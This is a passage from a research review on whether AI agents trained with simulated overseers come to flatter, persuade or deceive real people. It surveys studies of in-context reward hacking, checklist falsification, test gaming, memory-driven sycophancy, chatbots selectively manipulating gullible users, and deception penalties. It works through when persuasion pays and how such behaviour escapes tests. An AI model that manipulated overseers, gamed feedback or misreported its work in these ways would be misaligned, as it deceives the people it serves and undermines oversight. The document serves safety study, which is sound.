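| 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.14 | −0.007 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.01 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.27 | +0.03 |

Two approvals are enough, but a refusal multiplies the odds that the overseer is responsive by 0.10/0.40, or one quarter, which more than cancels three approvals. The evidence can also mislead, because an unresponsive overseer would approve two persuasive drafts in a row 36% of the time.

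An overseer's remark can be much stronger evidence than her approval. If a responsive overseer is 20 times as likely as an unresponsive one to say that a message won her over, hearing it once raises the probability that she is responsive from 0.10 to 0.69.

Learning which phrasing works is slower. Suppose the agent starts out thinking a phrasing is equally likely to raise approval from 0.60 to 0.90 or to have no effect. If the phrasing does work, the agent needs about 13 drafts on average to reach odds of twenty to one that it does, and it may have several phrasings to test.

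Language models can do this kind of calculation, though not reliably. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning first. In the simpler version of a test about classifying invented proteins, modern reasoning models computed the exact probabilities and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. But that test gave the models the starting probabilities, whereas the drafting agent won't be told the relevant figures (0.1, 0.6 and 0.9).

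*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to working out what an overseer is like. Models saw a user's film ratings one at a time and had to infer which of four types the user belonged to, then predict the user's rating of another film. Among seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones inferred the type more accurately but did not reliably use it to improve their predictions. In a separate coin-tossing task, larger models often became too confident. An overconfident policy might start persuading after one approval instead of two.

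Long interactions may cause further errors. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' belief updates in strategic games deviate more from Bayes' rule as play continues.

### Someone has to persuade first

An overseer approves a plain draft with probability 0.60 whether or not she is responsive to persuasion, so her approval doesn't change the odds that she is. So an agent that writes only plain drafts can learn nothing about persuasion from its own approval record, however long it works. It first has to use persuasion, whether out of habit, by accident or as an experiment.

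A stronger habit produces evidence sooner. A policy that persuades in 20% of its drafts will write two persuasive drafts in about ten attempts. In the earlier calculation, strong training pressure reduced the rate to about one in 600, so two persuasive drafts would take about 1,200 attempts. An accident, such as a chance mention of the overseer's home town, could provide evidence sooner.

An agent loses 0.02 on average by experimenting, so it won't experiment if it considers only the current draft, but it might if it plans for a long working relationship. Suppose it tries persuasion once, tries again only if the overseer approves, and persuades in every later draft if she approves both times. It loses about 0.025 on average over the two trials and gains about 0.004 on average from each later draft, so the experiment is worthwhile if at least seven more drafts follow.

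Language models have been poor at this kind of experimenting. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that models often settled early on a mediocre option in interactive search tasks. Simple strategies that alternated between trying new options and using the best one so far consistently beat them. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 models also tend to settle too early, and that they show a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model works out the right choice but doesn't make it.

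Other people can also supply the evidence. Suppose the approval log records that colleagues sent this overseer ten flattering proposals and she approved nine. If the agent treats those cases like its own, its estimate rises from 0.10 to about 0.52 before it has flattered anyone.

None of this leads to manipulation unless the policy values approval, or something that depends on it, and chooses its drafts partly by their expected effects.

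### Whether models learn from reward in context

A model does *in-context reinforcement learning* when it improves at a task by using attempts and rewards recorded in its input, while its weights stay fixed. If language models do this well, a deployed model could learn which phrasing persuades people even if no developer trained it to persuade.

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) gave models their previous attempts at a task, each with a numerical reward, and asked them to try again. In Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. After 50 rounds, GPT-4.1 had solved 90% of the puzzles, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts and the researchers kept the best. The rewards were GPT-4.1's own estimates of how promising each step was. Performance fell when the researchers removed the rewards or kept only the last three attempts, as we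 would expect if the model was learning from a record of what had worked.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, dispute this interpretation. When they kept the recorded attempts the same but reversed, randomised or omitted the rewards, models still improved almost as much. In a further test with six models and two sets of programming problems, only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem showed an improvement that depended on correct rewards.

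Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models mostly imitated what they saw. Putting earlier programs in the input raised the share of new programs that matched one of them from 16% to 34%. The share fell only to about 27% when every earlier program was labelled a failure, and to about 30% when the model was told to try something different.

The two studies share one benchmark, a text game about science experiments, on which Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini and Kwon and colleagues used a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. Kwon and colleagues did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters or systems that turn their experience into written lessons, and current agents may be that large and write such lessons. So their result is a reason to doubt that every model learns from bare approvals, but it is weak evidence that the strongest models can't.

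If the drafting agent's history contains a few flattering drafts, it may imitate them and write more, even if they never worked. The same tendency to imitate would help an agent with a long history of plain drafts keep writing plain ones.

### In-context reward hacking

A model can also use feedback during deployment to find ways of scoring well that its users did not want, with no change to its weights. Pan and colleagues identified this behaviour, called *in-context reward hacking*, in 2024. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a GPT-4 agent that repeatedly revised tweets to get more engagement also made them more toxic. This early result is close to the case of the drafting agent because nobody asked for toxicity and the agent changed its writing to get a reaction from readers.

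Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet experiment with four models. Toxicity tended to rise in 76% of GPT-4's runs, 85% of Llama 3.1 405B's and 55% of GPT-3.5's. We would expect about half if toxicity drifted at random. GPT-3.5 also scored the tweets' engagement, so the experiment shows adaptation to a simulated audience.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) shows how much written reflection can increase dishonest behaviour. In one task, a model could get a high reward only by falsifying a checklist to show research it had not done. GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts. When it could see its low reward, reflect on how to improve and try again, it falsified the checklist in 2% of runs. For the three other models tested, the rate rose from close to zero to as much as 97%, and more capable models generally needed fewer rounds. These figures probably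 overstate the risk in ordinary work, because honest conduct could never earn a high reward in this task. But they show that a behaviour too rare to appear in thousands of single attempts can become common once a model sees feedback.

The drafting agent could therefore pass thousands of tests that each cover a single proposal and still begin persuading an overseer in its second week of working with them.

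More recent models also follow feedback too readily. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models programming problems in which two of the test cases had wrong expected answers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both abandoned correct programs to satisfy the wrong tests. The models often decided that they had misread the problem and solved a different one, and only a minority of the faulty changes were obvious tricks. Similarly, a drafting agent might come to believe that praising the overseer's team is part of a good proposal.

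### Does training among unresponsive people weaken this adaptation?

Training on an unresponsive overseer could leave the policy's capacity to learn in context intact and only lower its starting estimate that people respond. In that case, evidence can still correct the estimate. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an ideal learner's beliefs converge on the true task as examples accumulate, as long as its training gave that task a probability above zero. In the drafting example, a lower starting estimate means a longer delay:

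| Starting probability that the overseer is responsive | Approvals in a row before persuading pays |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 8 |
| 0.001 | 14 |
| 0 | Never |

A policy built from a language model is almost certainly not in the last row, because its original training text is full of examples of people changing their minds.

Training could instead weaken the agent's capacity to learn in context. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) reports that agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning often adapt poorly through trial and error. In its experiments, agents rewarded for their results over several linked attempts learned to explore and use feedback. A developer who treats every proposal as a separate episode may therefore produce a policy that learns little from its history.

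Developers usually want an agent that learns its overseer's preferences. They might train it to make a series of proposals to each modelled overseer, with one overseer wanting the budget first and another wanting a list of risks. None of these overseers can be manipulated, but the training rewards the agent for working out what each one approves of. Among real people, the agent could use the same skill to discover that one of them approves more readily when flattered.

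The programming experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that a policy can learn to resist feedback if some of the feedback in training is wrong. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model made 229 reward-hacking changes before reinforcement learning and 855 after reinforcement learning with accurate test results. When the training also included wrong test results, so that following them lowered the score, the number fell to 85. However, the model then scored slightly lower on a separate set of problems, apparently because it had become too cautious about using feedback.

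Training with an unresponsive overseer whose approval reflects merit is like training with the accurate tests, because a policy does better by taking the overseer's verdicts seriously. The closest equivalent of the wrong tests is the recommender set-up, in which simulated people respond but their changed preferences don't count towards the score. That set-up might teach a policy to disregard approval won by flattery, but nobody seems to have tested whether the policy would still do so with real overseers.

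### What long-term memory changes

Without stored memory, an agent's estimate resets whenever a conversation ends. With memory, evidence that arrives months apart can add up. Sharing memory between copies of the agent speeds this up. A policy that persuades once in 600 drafts would take 1,200 drafts to do it twice, but a hundred copies would need 12 drafts each. What they learned about one overseer could also raise their estimate for others.

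*MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this deliberately. It sells motor insurance to the same customers over ten years of annual renewals. For each customer, it records estimates of trust and price sensitivity, which kinds of appeal seemed to work, and how past negotiations went. It also keeps a library of persuasive replies with explanations of why they worked. The underlying model's weights never change. With a small Qwen model, adding these records and the library raised persuasiveness from 3.2 to 4.1 out of 5, as judged by another language model. Language models also wrote most of the customers' words, so the result shows that such a system is feasible but not how well it would sell to people.

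Memory can also make a model more agreeable, even when nobody intends it to persuade. *Sycophancy* is a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, and it may win approval that the work doesn't deserve. *PersistBench* (2026) found that switching off long-term memory substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models tested, though about 30% of replies still failed. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy with dedicated memory systems than when models reread old chats, and traced much of the increase to the step that extracts facts to save. However, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles did not increase sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout.

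### Limiting memory and feedback

A developer could erase the drafting agent's memory after every proposal. Each estimate would then start at 0.10, and a single approval could raise it only to 0.14, which is too low to make persuasion worthwhile. This protection depends on the evidence being weak and the starting estimate being low. It would fail if an overseer said outright that flattery had won her over, or if the policy started with an estimate of 0.2.

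It would also make the agent less useful. In the insurance experiment, the memory that made the small model more persuasive also raised its score for meeting customers' requests from 2.6 to 3.6. Kirti and colleagues also removed one part of the memory at a time, and each removal lowered both scores below those of the model with no memory. These lower scores may reflect a damaged system more than the value of each part, so a developer can't use them to tell which parts are safe to drop.

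Another option is to filter what the agent saves. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) calls for tests of such filters that measure both safety and how much of the benefit of personalisation remains. A filter could keep "wants the budget first" and reject "more lenient after a compliment". A note such as "prefers short summaries late in the day" would be harder to classify, because the agent could use it either to spare a tired reader or to exploit one.

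The form of the notes also matters. In the experiments by Kwon and colleagues, replacing old programs with written summaries reduced copying to about 12%, below the rate with no history. Using summaries could stop a habit of flattery from reinforcing itself. But the models in the checklist task came to cheat through written reflection, so someone would have to check the summaries.

Developers could also withhold outcomes. If the agent never learns whether the overseer approved a draft, approvals can't change its estimate. But then it can't learn which proposals were bad, and it may infer the decision anyway when the project receives money. Developers would lose less useful feedback if they hid the overseer's decision but passed on comments about the proposal's merits, preferably from a reviewer who has not read the agent's covering message. The agent could then learn to write better proposals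 while finding out much less about what sways the person who approves them.

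## Experiments that train on simulated people and test on real ones

A policy that adapts to people during deployment starts from what it learned from simulated people. Researchers have begun to measure how well this learning carries over to real people. Their experiments mostly test whether the assistants are useful, not whether they manipulate anyone, but some do train on simulated people and test on real ones.

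### One assistant, several kinds of simulated user

Suh and colleagues ran the most controlled of these experiments. They took a small assistant, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and trained copies of it by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. All the simulated users were built on the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- The basic role-player had instructions to act as a human with a particular aim.
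- The second role-player picked up the conversation after a real person's opening message.
- The third did the same but also received a random persona, such as an impatient user.
- The fitted simulator had further training to reproduce what people wrote in about 270,000 real conversations with chatbots.

Two other language models scored each finished conversation, and their average score was the reward. These judges knew what the simulated user wanted, while the assistant had to find out by talking to the user. The simulated users were frozen simulators that reacted to the assistant, but their approval was not the reward.

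The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each person worked with two of the assistants for at least five turns. At every turn they saw both replies side by side, chose the better one and continued from it.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the basic role-player, against the initial assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
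| Trained with the fitted simulator, against the initial assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fitted simulator, against the one trained with the basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

People noticed no improvement in the assistant trained with the basic role-player, although its training scores had risen greatly. The next table gives the judges' average scores, out of 100, for each assistant's conversations with each simulated user. The last row is a second fitted simulator, which learned from later conversations and was not used to train the assistants. Scores are comparable only within a row, because some simulated users are easier to please.

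| Simulated user in the test | Initial assistant | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with second role-player | Trained with third role-player | Trained with fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Second role-player | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Third role-player | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
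| Second fitted simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the basic role-player gained 20 points with that role-player and 12 with either fitted simulator, but nothing measurable with people. Suh and colleagues suggest testing across simulators as a practical substitute for testing on people, and the assistants' ranking in the table does fit the user study. But a developer who took the 12 points to mean that people would like the assistant better would have been wrong. One possible reason is that some of the gain reflects the tastes of these judges, which the assistants had trained to please.

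The mismatch also grew as conversations went on. The researchers compared the assistant trained with the fitted simulator to the one trained with the second role-player. When both talked to the fitted simulator, their scores fell in later turns, and the score of the assistant trained with the role-player fell faster. Its training had not included follow-up messages like these, so it handled them worse, and the conversation moved even further from its training data. When both talked to the second role-player, the gap between their scores stayed roughly flat. In the user study, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator also tended to win more often in later turns, though the estimates for single turns are imprecise. These conversations were only five turns long, while an assistant could spend months drafting proposals for one overseer.

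Using a more capable model as the role-player did not significantly help, but enlarging the fitted simulator did. When the simulator grew from 14 to 32 billion parameters, the assistant trained with it raised its win rate over the initial assistant from 68% to 75% on a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations. The fitted simulator's advantage over the basic role-player was largest in open-ended work such as creative writing, and there was no significant difference in mathematics or coding. So the choice of simulated user seems to matter most in tasks that depend on working out what someone wants, which is also where an agent has the most room to influence them.

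### Simulated customers make the work too easy

The role-players' politeness can distort tests as well as training. Zhou and colleagues, who found simulated customers more cooperative than people, also measured how this affects an agent's results. Their agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the airline and retail tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, completing 77.8% with the easiest one.

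When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. An agent trained with simulated customers like these gets little practice with people who are curt or angry, or who refuse to answer.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap on the same benchmark. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users, but with 82.4 to 84.4% of users simulated by three frontier models. The human figure is the same as the one Zhou and colleagues obtained with the older GPT-5.2 agent. If it comes from that earlier study, the gap of about 20 points reflects both a stronger agent and easier users. Zhou and colleagues tested the same agent with real and simulated users, so their gap of up to 14 points is the safer estimate.

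Simulated customers can also be unrealistically confused rather than unrealistically perfect. When small Qwen models that hadn't been trained to simulate users played the customers, the GPT-5.5 agent's success fell by 15 to 16 points. Telling a model to behave more like a person doesn't reliably help. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings, some of the simulator's habits became more like people's, but its overall index of resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

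### Building more realistic and varied simulators

If assistants trained with unrealistic simulated people disappoint real ones, the obvious remedy is to make the simulators more realistic. MIMESIS was built for this purpose. Its designers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on human messages and then on 2,155 conversations in which users had reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, they rewarded the model for showing, at suitable moments, 13 awkward habits such as judging an answer by an unstated standard or adding requirements after the work had begun.

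The researchers then froze the simulator and trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with it. Across eight kinds of task and nine unfamiliar simulated users, this agent averaged 29.5 points, compared with 26.1 for an agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and it did better with all nine. A further method, called coaching, raised the average to 31.1. MIMESIS writes a private thought before each message, and a coach model uses these thoughts to write notes on how the agent could have served the user better. The agent learns from the notes but doesn't see them once deployed.

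Phan and colleagues conclude that their agents transfer better to unfamiliar simulators, and they don't extend the claim to people. Suh and colleagues' results give a reason to be cautious about doing so, because their basic role-player also produced gains with unfamiliar simulators, but people did not notice those gains.

In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) kept a user simulator's weights fixed and added instructions describing different ways of talking, such as giving out one detail at a time. A program generated these personas. An automated search repeatedly rewrote the program, favouring versions whose simulated users resembled real ones individually and covered the range of real behaviour as a group. In a blind test, human judges took these simulated users for people 80.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as they did real users. They took the standard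 simulator's users for people 46.5% of the time.

The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of an agent on successful conversations. One copy learned only from conversations with the standard simulator, and the other from a mixture that included conversations with the varied personas. Thirty-six people held 239 live chats with the two agents.

| Result with real people | Standard simulator only | With varied personas |
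|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Chats with unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

These results are encouraging but uncertain. If each agent handled about half the chats, the standard error of the 6.9-point difference in completed tasks is about 6 points, so chance could easily account for it. Comparing chats on the same tasks, Chopra and colleagues estimate that the odds of success doubled. The drop in unwanted actions is somewhat stronger evidence, and it is more relevant to restraint because it concerns things the agent should not have done. But an unwanted action can be a mistake, such as cancelling the wrong order, rather than manipulation, such as talking a customer into cancelling.

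Training on more difficult simulated users does not always help. *Not Every User Says It All* made simulated customers harder to understand by deleting some of their sentences before the agent saw them. When tested with about 40% of sentences missing, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained on complete messages solved 41.2% of retail tasks, while one trained with 40% missing solved 39.2%. On booking tasks the two were nearly equal, at 74.6% and 74.8%. A new training method that gave separate credit to individual turns did improve results on the booking tasks when messages were incomplete. So exposure to a difficulty may teach an agent little if the reward doesn't single out the actions that dealt with it.

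The same problem could affect training with simulated overseers who react to the agent but whose changed preferences don't count towards the score. If the agent received only one score for hundreds of choices, at the end of a long project, it might learn little from swaying them.

### When influence is the skill

In a few experiments, the agent's task was to change what people did. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soups. They recorded people playing together and trained an agent on the recordings alone, without a simulator. They then changed the reward so that a soup earned double if the agent's human partner delivered it.

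The agent learned to leave a plate on the counter near its partner. In one game with a real person, the partner put down an onion, took the plate and served the soup. Nobody had used this tactic in the recordings, but they did contain parts of it. For example, some players had picked up a plate by mistake and put it down again. The training method estimates how much reward tends to follow each situation. If people who find a plate nearby tend to serve soup, the method assigns a high value to having a plate near the partner, and to any action that leads to that situation.

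In a second experiment, soups made only of tomatoes earned double. The agent estimated its partner's current plan from their recent moves. It blocked the way to the onions when the partner headed there, and returned to its own work once the partner turned to the tomatoes. With ten human participants, agents that tracked their partner's behaviour scored much higher than agents that did not.

The researchers also paired the agents with a scripted partner that always fetched onions and could not be influenced, and all the agents scored about the same. This was a sensible check that the better agents had succeeded by changing what people did. It also shows, as o3's failures against a program with fixed values do, that a test with an unresponsive partner can fail to reveal an agent's skill at influence.

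The experiment shows that a policy can assemble a new tactic from harmless pieces of human behaviour. A policy might therefore still work out how to manipulate someone even if every example of manipulation were removed from its training data. The experiment doesn't show that restraint breaks down, because these agents learned from people who did respond to influence, and the reward encouraged the agents to use those responses. The influence was also physical and served a shared score.

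Cicero, Meta's 2022 agent for the negotiation game Diplomacy, reached human-level play by combining a language model with strategic reasoning. Hong and colleagues contrast their own agents with those built for competitive games, which typically plan against a nearly perfect player and don't model the mistakes ordinary people make. A good record at Diplomacy doesn't show whether an agent is honest, since a player can win an ally with a fair proposal or a false promise. Checking its honesty requires comparing what the agent said with what it was planning at the time.

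The MIMESIS experiments contain a more recent test of influence that the headline averages conceal. One of the training environments, PersuadeGym, rewards the agent for persuading a simulated listener. These are its scores with eight listeners that it had not met in training:

| Simulated listener | Before training | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | MIMESIS with coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
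| GPT-5.6 | 57.5 | 45.2 | 61.9 | 68.7 |
| HumanLM-8B | 46.0 | 38.5 | 46.0 | 65.9 |
| Sotopia-7B | 48.8 | 46.4 | 59.1 | 64.7 |
| Ditto-8B | 50.4 | 42.5 | 63.5 | 56.8 |
| Osim-8B | 49.6 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 52.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.8 | 38.5 | 42.9 | 28.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.9 | 22.2 | 26.6 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.3 | 8.7 | 13.1 | 9.5 |

A ninth model, Claude Opus 5, refused to play the listener. Training with GPT-5.5 made the agent less persuasive with all of the other eight models, although its training included persuasion. Training with MIMESIS and coaching made it more persuasive with five listeners and less persuasive with three. A developer who checked only with Gemini would conclude that the agent had become harmless, while one who checked only with GPT-5.6 would conclude the opposite. We can't tell from these scores which listeners real people resemble.

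### Usefulness and restraint can transfer separately

We can't conclude from the 50.6% result that restraint learned with simulated people will fail to carry over to real ones, or that manipulation will, even if other lessons don't carry over.

Usefulness transfers when real people respond to the assistant's actions much as the simulated ones did. Restraint transfers when the assistant still doesn't manipulate people, even though they now respond to manipulation. If the drafting agent's approval rate falls when it moves from a simulated overseer to a real one, it may still be writing plain drafts but have misjudged what she wants to read, or it may have started to flatter her clumsily. If its approval rate holds steady, it could also be either writing plain drafts or flattering her.

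The outcomes these studies measured can't show whether an assistant succeeded by manipulating people. Participants in the study by Suh and colleagues described the best assistant's writing as natural and personal. Those are good qualities in a writing assistant, but people might also prefer one that flattered them, and a win rate counts both preferences the same way. Task success has a similar limitation, because an agent can complete a booking after misleading the customer about the alternatives.

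The simulated people also reacted to what the agents said. None of these experiments trained an agent on people whose judgement it could not change, so none tests the safety argument for training agents that way.

Researchers could adapt Suh and colleagues' design to test whether learned non-manipulation lasts. They could train three copies of one drafting agent, each with a different overseer: an unresponsive one, a frozen simulator that reacts, and a simulator that reacts but whose changed judgement doesn't count towards the score. All three agents could then draft proposals for real reviewers, including some for projects with known flaws. Besides approval rates, the researchers would need to record how often each agent used a manipulative passage, and whether reviewers approved flawed proposals more often after reading one.

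### Why a more realistic simulator can reward manipulation

A simulator that reproduces human behaviour well will also reproduce human weaknesses. Phan and colleagues give an example from a recorded conversation with someone practising English. The assistant says it has added two missing commas, but they are still missing from its corrected sentences. The real learner thanks it and moves on. Three frontier models, playing the learner, point out the mistake, but MIMESIS accepts the explanation, as the real learner did.

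MIMESIS gives the more realistic response, but it is worse for training honesty. If the user's satisfaction determines the reward, an assistant gains by sounding confident with MIMESIS and is caught out by the other three. This is only one example, but the problem is general, because people are sometimes tired, trusting and easily pleased, and any simulator that leaves this out is inaccurate.

In the drafting example, the incentive to persuade returns as the simulator improves. A persuasive passage raises a real overseer's probability of approval by 0.30 but, apart from its effect on approval, lowers the agent's reward by 0.05. Let *r* be the share of the increase in approval that the simulated overseer reproduces, from 0 for an unresponsive model to 1 for a perfect copy. Persuading then changes the agent's reward by 0.30*r* − 0.05, which is positive once *r* exceeds 1/6. The last two columns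 apply the earlier formula for training with a penalty, again starting from a base model that persuades in 20% of its drafts.

| Share of the real effect reproduced | Change in reward from persuading | Rate after training, β = 0.1 | Rate after training, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.05 | 13% | 0.2% |
| One sixth | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Half | +0.10 | 40% | Almost 100% |
| All | +0.25 | 75% | Almost 100% |

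If the penalty for moving away from the base model is weak, a simulator only half as easily swayed as a real person would be enough to teach the agent to persuade almost every time. The same increase in the simulator's realism could also make the agent better at understanding requests, so a developer who measured only usefulness would not notice the problem.

Varied simulated overseers discourage indiscriminate persuasion but reward an agent that learns whom to persuade. Suppose that half of them are suspicious, and that a persuasive passage lowers their probability of approval from 0.60 to 0.30, while the other half respond as before. An agent that persuades everyone then loses 0.05 per draft on average, so training discourages it. But an agent that can tell the two groups apart persuades only the trusting half and gains 0.125 per draft overall. MIMESIS could reinforce this selective persuasion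 if its coach used the simulated users' private thoughts to explain what had won them over.

Unrealistic reactions can reward manipulation too. Suh and colleagues warn that as an assistant changes during training, it may steer conversations toward situations missing from the human data used to fit the simulator. The simulator's replies then become less realistic, and the assistant can exploit the errors. They suggest retraining the simulator on new conversations between the updated assistant and real people. But the assistant may already have influenced those people, which would break the condition that Everitt and colleagues set for their model of the reader.

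A better approach is to make the simulated person's conversation realistic but not let that person score the assistant. Suh and colleagues partly did this by using separate judges, which stops the assistant from earning reward directly through the user's mood. But the judges read the whole conversation, so a user's warm replies might still raise the scores they give, and the assistant might learn to sway the judges themselves.

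The airline and retail benchmark goes further by scoring an agent on whether the final bookings and orders match a result fixed in advance, so the agent gains nothing by talking a customer into a different result. This is close to an unresponsive standard, but Zhou and colleagues found that people judged 70.6% of the interactions that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the failures were probably good solutions that the benchmark's designers had not anticipated. In others, the agent may have convinced a customer that it had solved a problem when it hadn't. A developer who switched to customers' own verdicts would give the agent credit for both.

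Another option, proposed by Suh and colleagues to limit the simulator's errors, is to start from many points in real conversations and simulate only a turn or two from each. Like the MONA method, this would not reward slow influence, but it would still reward a single flattering line that works at once. Suh and colleagues also note that an assistant trained this way may never learn to ask a question whose answer becomes useful only several turns later.

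## Does trained restraint carry over to new settings?

Some experiments measure a model's behavior directly instead of its usefulness. They test whether a model that behaves well in one setting, or with one kind of person, also behaves well in another. None involved training a policy on an unresponsive overseer, so they provide evidence about that case only by analogy.

### Good conduct towards everyone except the susceptible

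The chatbots that learned to invent bookings started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Williams and colleagues trained it in four kinds of conversation: talking through personal problems, booking tickets, advising on a risky choice, and discussing politics. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to write more like the highest-rated conversations and less like the lowest-rated ones.

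Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had shown almost none. Chatbots encouraged users to return to drugs or skip essential medication because the simulated users rated such replies highly.

Few real people would reward such advice, so the researchers then made only some users in the personal conversations *gameable*, meaning harmful replies could win their approval. The chatbot also saw a short history of each user, with hints about whether the user was gullible or independent. When 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to exploit them and behaved properly with the rest. In one comparison, two versions of a chef called Mateo used identical words to describe losing his temper at work and at home. The chatbot praised the independent Mateo for facing his problem. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that he should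 assert his dominance.

The earlier formula for training with a penalty shows why such a small share can be enough. It sets the odds of each output separately for each input, so the share of susceptible people affects how quickly the agent learns the exploit, but not the optimal policy. Suppose 2% of simulated overseers in the drafting example are persuadable, the agent can recognise them, and β is 0.01. The optimal policy uses persuasion on those overseers almost every time and on everyone else in 0.2% of drafts. Its overall rate is about 2.2%, but a test that left out the persuadable overseers would show only 0.2%.

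An overseer removes the reward for this kind of targeting only if it never responds to manipulation. A developer might try to build such an overseer by telling a language model to play hundreds of different managers with fixed standards. If a few of those managers softened when flattered, the agent could find them during training. It could also learn to recognise such people, and might then use that skill on real overseers.

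The experiment also shows that an agent's good conduct with most people can be weak evidence of how it will treat the rest. The same applies to an agent trained only on unresponsive overseers, whose good conduct with them can be weak evidence of how it will treat anyone who can be swayed.

### Why the remedies did little

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix standard safety data into every round of training. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbots' scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked. The tests also failed to detect targeted manipulation, since the chatbot that exploited 2% of users scored about the same as the original model.

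The other remedy used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped more, but it sometimes changed the form of the manipulation. In the booking conversations, filtering could stop the chatbot from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking. It told one user who wanted a film festival pass that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. Such replies are harder for a filter to catch because they could be honest advice.

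In the conversations about personal problems and politics, the chatbots learned to produce harmful replies consistently, even though the filter removed much of the harmful material. They had trained only on borderline replies that the filter classified as harmless. Rewarding small lapses can therefore lead to larger ones. For the drafting agent, a habit of warm but irrelevant praise might be such a lapse, if some simulated overseers rewarded it.

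All these results come from simulated users and one small model. The researchers did not test the trained chatbots on real people, partly because doing so could have been unethical.

### Penalising deception

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play a seller trying to persuade a buyer to view a house, and penalised it for misleading the buyer. The model knew the truth about five features of the house. Another language model played the buyer, who was trusting and could be misled.

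The penalty used *belief misalignment*, which is how much the distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth grows over a conversation, divided by the number of the speaker's turns. Suppose the house has no garage and the buyer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of one. If the seller talks about how easy parking is and the buyer's estimate rises to 90%, the distance from the truth grows from 0.5 to 0.9. The seller has misled the buyer without saying anything false. If the seller admits there is no garage, the distance shrinks, so the measure does not count honest persuasion as deception.

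Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of the simulated conversations were. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.67 for a count of deceptive statements.

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model in several ways. Belief misalignment here is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
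| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained for task reward only, with KTO | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained to reduce deception, with KTO | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Trained to imitate filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained to reduce deception, with PPO | 0.40 | 0.11 |

In the best result from Abdulhai and colleagues, training with a penalty for deception reduced deception by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned version, or by about 74% compared with the base model they actually trained. They say that performance did not suffer significantly, but average task reward fell by about a quarter. The penalty may not be the cause, because the model trained only for task reward lost just as much. Imitating filtered conversations removed less deception but kept the full task reward.

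The researchers trained the model on about 9,700 pairs of dialogues and tested it on 2,400 others from the same house-selling task. The listeners were simulated in both training and testing, and people only rated transcripts. So the experiment shows that a penalty can teach a model not to mislead a familiar kind of listener, but not whether it would be as honest with a sceptical buyer or a real person, or when selling a different product.

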